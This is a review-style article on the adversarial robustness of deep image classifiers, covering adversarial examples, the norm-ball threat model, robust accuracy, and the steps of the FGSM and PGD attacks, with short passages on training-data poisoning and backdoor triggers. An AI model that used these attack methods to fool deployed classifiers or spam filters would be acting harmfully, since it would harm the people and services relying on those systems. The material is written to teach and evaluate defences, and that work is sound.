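# Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks: The Requirement, the Threat Model and the Accuracy Gap

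## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. In a well-known illustration, which OpenAI takes from a 2014 paper, an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network now labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when given such inputs. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks that classify images, though *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists the same weakness in networks that locate and track objects, process text and recognise speech.

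### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores a colour image as a long row of numbers, three for each pixel. Researchers mostly work with two public collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Much of the early work used MNIST, an easier collection of greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each.

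A deep neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as the model's confidence in each class. The class with the highest score becomes the answer.

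Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice is L(θ, x, y) = −log p, where θ is the weights, x is the input, y is the correct label and p is the network's confidence in y. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes this gradient on a new batch of examples and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

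Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input x, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker then shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Most attacks on neural networks start from this step.

Developers judge a trained classifier by its accuracy on test images held out of training. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018), by Ian Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, states that this practice assumes training and test inputs come independently from the same probability distribution. If they do, 95% accuracy on the test images is a fair estimate of accuracy on new images from that distribution. The assumption can fail by accident, for example when the images come from a different camera. An attacker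 breaks it deliberately by picking the inputs on which the model does worst. Average accuracy on ordinary images reveals very little about accuracy on those inputs, so a network can classify nearly every test image correctly and still fail on a slightly altered copy of each one.

### A wide sense and a narrow sense

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, it means any input that an attacker made to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. In the narrow sense, the attacker takes an input that the model classifies correctly and changes it slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term this way, for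 examples from a dataset with small worst-case changes. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, which suggests how loose the usage has been, and it is still unsettled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, uses a definition between the two, which covers any input that someone has altered under some constraint to deceive a model.

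Four cases show where the definitions part. The altered panda is an adversarial example in both senses.

Image spam is an adversarial example only in the wide sense. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that spammers began in 2005 to put their messages in attached pictures, where text filters would miss them. When the filters began to extract text from pictures, spammers covered the pictures with random noise patterns. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, such a picture has no starting point. The spammer composes it from scratch and cares only that the recipient can read the advertisement.

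Suppose a classifier labels a dog in a hot-dog costume as a hot dog. If the owner dressed the dog for a party without thinking of a classifier, this is an ordinary mistake on an unusual input and fits neither definition. The same photograph would meet the wide definition if someone had chosen the costume to fool a classifier, but it would still fail the narrow one because a costume is a large change. So under the wide definition, nobody can tell from the pixels alone whether an image is an adversarial example.

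A photograph blurred by camera shake has no adversary behind it either. If an attacker chose the blur for its effect on the model, the photograph would count as an adversarial example in the wide sense, and perhaps also in the narrow sense if the blur were slight. Researchers usually define how slight the change must be with a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original.

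Under both senses, the model's answer must be wrong. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of an attacker who paints a yield symbol over a stop sign. A classifier that then outputs "yield" is right, because the attacker has changed the correct label along with the image. Work on small changes therefore limits the attacker to those that don't change how a person would label the image.

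### Other ways for a model to fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for a mistake by the model, whereas an ordinary test error occurs on an input that nobody chose to cause one. The search succeeds even near inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Random noise disrupts a network much less than a calculated change does. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Calculated changes of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to zero on the network they were computed for.

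Fog, snow, blur and worn lenses also degrade accuracy. Tekeste and colleagues treat these natural shifts as a related but distinct problem, because no adversary is searching for the worst case. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may depend on assumptions about the attacker that do not follow from natural variation in the data. Good accuracy in bad weather is therefore not evidence that a network can resist attack.

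Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data, and the trained model then makes mistakes on inputs that nobody has altered. Mason (2008) forwarded to the mailing list of the spam filter SpamBayes the abstract of a study in which researchers made the filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They sent it spam containing entire dictionaries of ordinary words. The filter came to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

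A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model. In the version that Biggio and Roli describe, the attacker manipulates a trained network and publishes it for others to build on. The network behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger. For example, it might classify a stop sign with a particular mark as a speed-limit sign. The marked sign looks much like an adversarial example, but adversarial examples in the usual sense exploit weaknesses that arise from training without an attacker's interference.

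### From spam filters to deep networks

The study of these attacks began around 2004, with email. Many papers date it to 2014, when the work of Szegedy and colleagues became widely known. Biggio and Roli called this the field's primary misconception in 2017, and Tekeste and colleagues were still correcting it in 2026. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the data arise independently of the person who mines them. Spammers and fraudsters violate this assumption because they change their behaviour once they learn how the classifier works.

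The spam filters of the time were often linear. They gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. A spammer could misspell the words with the highest weights and add words with negative weights until the total fell below the threshold. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), the programmer John Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words attached. He used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter to find which words were best to add. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption as unrealistic and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer the filter.

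For some time researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the classifier was nonlinear. The result misled people because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for the nonlinear one.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's own decision function. Their target was a PDF detector that counted keywords in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so the researchers allowed only additions. Five to ten extra keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard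 classifier of the period. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their decision function was nearly flat in many places, which left the gradient search with no direction to follow. Once the researchers added a term that drew each file towards known legitimate ones, the search worked on neural networks as well. This was an early example of a recurring problem in the field, in which a model appears robust only because the attack failed.

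### The discovery in image networks

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon through a different approach. They wanted, according to Biggio and Roli, to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

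Their method treats the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, it seeks the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, such that the network classifies x + r as l and every pixel stays within its permitted range. This problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss with respect to the wrong label. They searched over the weight c for a solution that the network classified as l.

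They tried this on several small MNIST networks, on AlexNet (the ImageNet classifier that had made deep learning famous the year before) and on a network of about a billion parameters that other researchers had trained on YouTube images. For every network and every sample they tried, they report finding an adversarial example that was close to the original and hard to distinguish from it by eye. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

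Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model often fools another. They split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves, then trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network on the other. They altered test digits to fool one of the first two networks and showed the altered digits to all three.

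| Change to the test digits | Errors of the attacked network | Errors of a differently shaped network, same half | Errors of a network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient change (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits, so the 5.9% in the top row is a weak effect. The paper's statement that a "relatively large fraction" of examples transfers fits the enlarged changes far better than the minimal ones. But the difference between 43% and the 2.7% for noise of equal size is too large to be explained by the quirks of a single network.

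Transfer matters because it lets an attacker work without access to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on only 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labelled them by querying the target. Attacks computed on the substitute worked almost as well as direct attacks. (Biggio and Roli claim this as the first demonstration of transfer, while Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot credit Szegedy and colleagues.) The transfer rate depends heavily on the pair of models. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report rates for five types of classifier on MNIST, from deep networks to decision trees, and the rates between different types range from under 1% to over 80%.

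Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among normal inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that two networks would be unlikely to have the same pockets, so it would be very surprising for adversarial examples to transfer between them. They proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who changes every value by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about ε·m·√n if the weights are equal in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attacker's shift is about 55 times as large. Models that learned similar weights from similar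 data would then be vulnerable to the same changes. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both models misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

The explanation has held up only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured exactly where networks are linear. An image and its adversarial counterpart usually lay in different linear regions, and the networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. Yet the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their theory, a single step along the sign of the gradient, works well. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples even in fully connected networks with random weights.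 In such networks, the weakness cannot come from bad training data or overfitting, because they are untrained.

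## The standard threat model of small, norm-bounded changes

Whether a network counts as robust depends on the limits set for the attacker. Researchers state these limits in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker without limits could replace the input photograph with a different one, or flip bits in the network's weights.

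Most research on image classifiers uses the same threat model, in which the attacker may change an image only slightly. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers under it, and *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) still calls the most common version "the field-standard threat model".

### The rules

A defender trains a classifier and an attacker tries to make it fail. The rules are as follows:

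- The defender moves first, by training the model and fixing its weights.
- The attacker receives an image x and its correct label y from the test data, and has no say in which image it is.
- The attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture, its weights and any defence. Researchers call this the white-box setting.
- The attacker picks a perturbation δ for that particular image and adds it to the pixel values. Its size ‖δ‖p must not exceed the budget ε, and every value of x + δ must stay within the permitted range, usually 0 to 1.
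- In an untargeted attack, the attacker succeeds if the model gives any label other than y. In a targeted attack, only one particular wrong label counts.

The allowed images form a norm ball of radius ε around x. A model withstands the untargeted attack on x if it predicts y for every image in the ball, including x itself. If the model misclassifies x, the attacker succeeds with δ = 0.

Untargeted attacks are easier for the attacker, so resisting them is a stricter test of a model. On ImageNet, for example, an untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar breed. RobustBench scores models on untargeted attacks.

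The outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves second. Gilmer and colleagues note that any attack that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. A defender who moves second can collect samples from that distribution and train on them or learn to detect them. An attacker who moves second can design each perturbation around the finished model, which leaves the defender no fixed distribution to study. Several published detectors of adversarial examples failed for this reason once attackers accounted for them.

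### Why the attacker knows the model

The white-box rule comes from computer security, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 work. Under this principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. In cryptography, the encryption algorithm is public and only the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders of neural networks cannot reasonably expect to keep their algorithm secret either, even when attackers have no direct access to the model.

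They do let a defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input qualify. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A model that resists a fully informed (white-box) attacker also resists a less informed one with the same budget, but the reverse does not hold. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection because attacks often transfer between models. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) therefore treats white-box attacks as the hardest case and the focus of rigorous evaluation.

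The assumption of full knowledge is also useful where nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A search that uses full knowledge of the model has a much better chance of finding it.

### Four measures of size

A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a norm reduces the list to a single size. The general formula is ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p), and researchers mostly use four versions:

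- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than ε. The result looks like faint static over the whole image.
- **ℓ2** is the ordinary straight-line length, √(Σδi²). The attacker may spread a very faint change over the picture or make a stronger one in a small region.
- **ℓ1** is the sum of the absolute changes. It costs the attacker the same to change one value by 0.5 as to change fifty values by 0.01.
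- **ℓ0** is the number of values that change at all, by whatever amount. (It falls outside the formula and is not strictly a norm.) The attacker may turn a few pixels any colour, which leaves visible specks.

Attacks under ℓ1 tend to concentrate on a few pixels, but they don't have to. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that attacks on standard models remained largely effective when a cap on the change to any single value forced them to spread out. On adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images, the results varied with the model and the attack.

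The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, according to the paper that introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses 12 for ℓ1. The table applies the norms to three changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
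| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value moves by 2/255 | 3,072 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| *Budget* | – | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The value of 1.74 is 8/255 multiplied by √3,072 (about 55). A perturbation that just fits the ℓ∞ budget can therefore have an ℓ2 length three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows, so neither ball contains the other. Although the white pixel and the static over the whole picture look very different, they have almost the same ℓ2 length.

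A budget is meaningful only for a particular dataset. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. But a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so changing each one by 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. On MNIST, researchers often allow an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget.

### Why the label has to stay the same

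The ball is useful because researchers assume that the original label is still correct for every image in it. Croce and colleagues state that researchers choose ε so that this should hold for each ordinary input. An attacked picture of a frog then keeps the label "frog" from the test data, so a computer can score any number of attacks without a person checking the altered pictures.

The scoring depends on the assumption that perturbations within the budget do not change the correct answer. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that robust accuracy measures whether the model's answer stays the same, not whether it is correct for the altered image. If a perturbation within the budget turned a 3 into an 8, a model would be marked wrong for correctly answering "8" and credited with robustness for still answering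 "3".

### What the ball leaves out

Many changes that people barely notice fall far outside the ball. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, shifting its contents one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, which is almost twenty times the usual budget. Photographs have softer edges, but any sharp edge has a similar effect.

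Rotations have the same problem, and networks handle them badly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels. A standard model's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the unaltered images to 5.9% under the worst such combination of rotation and shift.

A sticker also falls outside the standard threat model, because it changes a few pixels a lot. A 5 × 5 pixel patch covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the change can have an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 8.7. An ℓ0 budget could allow the patch, but it would also allow the same number of altered values scattered anywhere in the image.

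### What the ball lets in

The ball can also contain images whose true label differs from that of the original image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) studies such images and calls them invariance-based adversarial examples. A small change alters the true label but not the model's answer, which is the reverse of the usual adversarial example.

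The paper reports fundamental trade-offs between the two kinds of error. A model that gives the same answer throughout a ball resists ordinary adversarial examples there, but it also misclassifies any image in the ball whose true label has changed. A proof of robustness does not prevent these errors, because it guarantees only that the model's answer will not change.

The risk that an allowed change alters the correct label grows with the budget. The ℓ∞ change of 0.3 often allowed on MNIST can make faint strokes appear or existing ones fade, while a change of 8/255 to a colour photograph is much harder to see. Measuring how often labels change at a given budget requires a separate test with human judges.

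Muthukumar and colleagues show why no single radius can solve both problems. They alter an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave the rose hip recognisable to people, but the fourth change moves the picture towards another class and alters its label. Because all four changes are the same size, an ℓ∞ ball around the original photograph contains either all of them or none. The budget in this example is enormous, but the difficulty is general. People judge a change by its effect on the content of the picture, which a norm does not measure.

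### Whether robustness carries over between norms

The choice of norm matters because training a model against one kind of change generally does not protect it against the others. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 (half the usual limit), ℓ1 changes of up to 2,000/255 (about 7.8), and rotations and shifts. They then let the attacker choose the more damaging of two kinds of change for each image.

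| What the model trained against | Accuracy when the attacker may use ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | Accuracy when the attacker may use ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift only | – | 0.0% |
| Both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The model trained against ℓ∞ scored 71.0% against an attacker limited to ℓ∞, so most of its robustness disappeared when the attacker could choose the attack. Training against ℓ1 transferred better, giving 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞. Training against rotations gave about 83% accuracy under rotations but 0% under ℓ∞.

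*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang et al., 2019) also found that robustness to one type of change did not always imply robustness to another, and sometimes reduced it. Training against elastic deformations, which stretch and bend the image, transferred poorly to other types of change.

Mathematical guarantees can also hold for one norm and not another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*, trained an MNIST model by combining adversarial training under ℓ∞ with a method that makes ℓ1 robustness easier to prove. They proved that the model's error under ℓ1 attack was at most 15.7%. The best bound they could prove under ℓ∞ was 100%, which is no guarantee, although the ℓ∞ attacks they ran caused errors on only 9.4% of the digits.

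Tramèr and Boneh also give a reason why robustness to different norms can conflict. They construct a simple task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is random noise shifted slightly towards the label.

For example, take 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label. Their sum has an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400 and reverses its sign in nearly all cases, but moves the strong feature by only 0.04. With an ℓ1 budget of 2, an attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2, which almost never changes its sign.

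A classifier therefore resists ℓ∞ attacks if it relies on the strong feature and ℓ1 attacks if it relies on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do well against both, since any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove a nearly equal bound for ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

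They caution that their task is much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not prove that the same trade-off exists for photographs. The CIFAR-10 results suggest a milder conflict. The model trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks reached 61.1% accuracy against both. It could have reached 66.2% if it had matched the specialised model on each attack and failed on the same images under both.

### Proposed replacements

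One proposal keeps norm balls but uses several at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini et al., 2019) defines the allowed set as the union of the balls, so the attacker may pick whichever norm works best on each image. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) found that two methods of training for several norms produced models almost twice as accurate on the union as the best model not trained for several norms. These models were only slightly less accurate on unaltered images than other robust models, and some of their robustness extended to kinds of change absent from training.

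Accuracy under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up from 15.86% for an earlier method. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reports 39.65%, compared with 73.58% on unaltered images.

Adding more kinds of change to the threat model still leaves out their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker apply part of a rotation and part of an ℓ∞ perturbation to the same image. Their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though it had been trained against both kinds of change. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 perturbations lowered accuracy by only about three points. Against a linear classifier, this second mixture gives the attacker no advantage, because it shifts the score by a weighted average of the shifts from the two full perturbations, which cannot exceed the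 larger shift.

Another proposal replaces pixel distance with a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the relationship between norms and human perception as "not straightforward" and reviews several such measures. Many of them compare the internal features that a neural network computes for each picture. DreamSim, for instance, was trained on a large set of human judgements of similarity. But these networks also have adversarial examples, as Muthukumar and colleagues note, so an attacker may find a picture that looks different to people but has a small distance under the measure.

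Muthukumar and colleagues propose a budget that depends on the direction of the change. For a given image, they call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it would change the true label. They estimate these directions by drawing lines from the image to training examples of other classes. For each unsafe direction, they divide the distance the perturbation moves along it by the distance to the class boundary in that direction. The perturbation's threat is the largest of these ratios. Noise and blur mostly move the image in other directions, so they score low even when they are large. In their tests, the measure separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, without requiring a second neural network. However, it depends on which training images are available, and a straight line between two photographs only crudely models how one object could come to look like another.

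*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) removes the distance limit altogether. It proposes a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any picture that human judges unanimously identify as one or the other. A model may abstain when it is unsure, but it loses if it makes a single confident mistake. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money. This contest tests something much closer to reliable recognition than norm-bounded attacks do. However, people must judge every successful attack, so the rules limit each team to ten attacks a day, whereas a computer can run millions of attacks within a norm ball in the same time.

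### The case for keeping the ball

Researchers who defend the norm ball mostly accept these criticisms. Zhao calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", and values it because it makes the attacker's power explicit and lets others reproduce the test. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) go further and call robustness within norm balls the foundation for other kinds of robustness.

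Mangal and colleagues argue that methods developed for norm balls also work for some other kinds of change. The rotated versions of an image do not form a norm ball in pixel space, but a single number, the angle, describes each rotation, so researchers can bound the angle and apply the same techniques to it. They also argue that nobody can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to support a proof. If researchers use a second network to decide which images are similar, an attacker may fool both networks at once, and any guarantee that relies on the second network then fails. This is a good reason to use norm balls for proofs, but a weaker reason to use them for tests that people can check by eye.

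The main argument for treating robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a requirement is that a model must have it before it can pass a harder test. Croce and colleagues call this robustness "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues write that a model without it will almost certainly lack robustness under more realistic threat models too.

That follows only if the more realistic attacker can also make the small changes in the ball. An attacker who can edit the pixels of an uploaded file can do so, but one who can only turn an object in front of a camera cannot choose each pixel's value. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the standard model assumes complete control over the input. Tramèr and Boneh's rotation-trained model is a counterexample to the general claim, because it withstood most rotations and shifts but had no robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

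## Robust accuracy and the attacks that measure it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a model f and n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, the formula is

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, and xᵢ + δ must stay within the permitted pixel range. Because the formula takes the minimum over the ball, a single misclassified point there makes the image count as an error. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, and accuracy can only fall or stay the same as ε grows.

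Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image, but measuring robust accuracy exactly would mean checking the whole ball around each image. Even if the attacker could only raise each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, lower it by 8/255 or leave it alone, the number of combinations would have 1,466 digits. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a program that searches the ball for a misclassified image, and count the images on which the search fails.

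Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If an attack finds a misclassified image in the ball, this shows that the model fails on that input, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the model once. But if the attack finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. If a model errs on 400 of 1,000 test images under attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be zero, because only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

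Sometimes results show that an attack missed perturbations that would have succeeded. In one experiment in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, an ℓ1 attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 63.50% of the images that the model had classified correctly. When the researchers also forbade changes of more than 4/255 to any single value, the success rate rose to 67.25%. The extra limit only removes options, so the first attack must have missed successful perturbations that were available to it.

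### Related measures

Accuracy under random noise measures how a model performs on typical perturbations, while robust accuracy depends on the worst one. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the first measure called probabilistic robustness. For an image x with label y, it is the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution. If one in a million perturbations in the ball causes a misclassification, the image has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9999% but does not count toward robust accuracy.

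Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more practical because many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below some threshold. That argument is good when perturbations are random, but not when an attacker searches for the rare failure. In their benchmark of 229 models on seven datasets, adversarial training improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness in most cases. Methods designed for probabilistic robustness kept clean accuracy higher but reduced worst-case robustness somewhat.

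Another measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, r(x) = min ‖δ‖p such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. An image counts towards robust accuracy at budget ε exactly when r(x) is greater than ε. If four images have smallest perturbations of 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255), robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4/255 and 50% at 8/255. An attack can only overestimate r(x), just as it can only overestimate robust accuracy.

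The smallest perturbations that make a model misclassify each input give its robust accuracy at every budget. The choice of budget can change which model looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack comes from a linear model, which computes a score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), which makes it ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible increase in the score is therefore ε·Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

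If a score weights each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by either m or −m, the worst perturbation at ε = 8/255 shifts the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. If each value instead changes by 8/255 in a random direction, the shift has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 1.7m. When the correct class leads by 10m, the worst perturbation changes the answer, while a random one would need a shift nearly six standard deviations from the mean.

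Close to an input x, a deep network's loss is roughly linear: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL·δ. The gradient takes the place of a linear model's single weight vector w, so the same argument gives δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation per image.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused errors on 99.9% of digits for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of deeper network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. Its error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%, so training on random noise barely helped.

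For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the ball, so one long step may fail to find an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to serve as a strong test. Many defences stop FGSM almost completely, but some do so only by making the gradient misleading near the original image.

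### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step η in the direction of the gradient's sign.
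4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the edge of the ball, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the model's answer is wrong or the steps run out.

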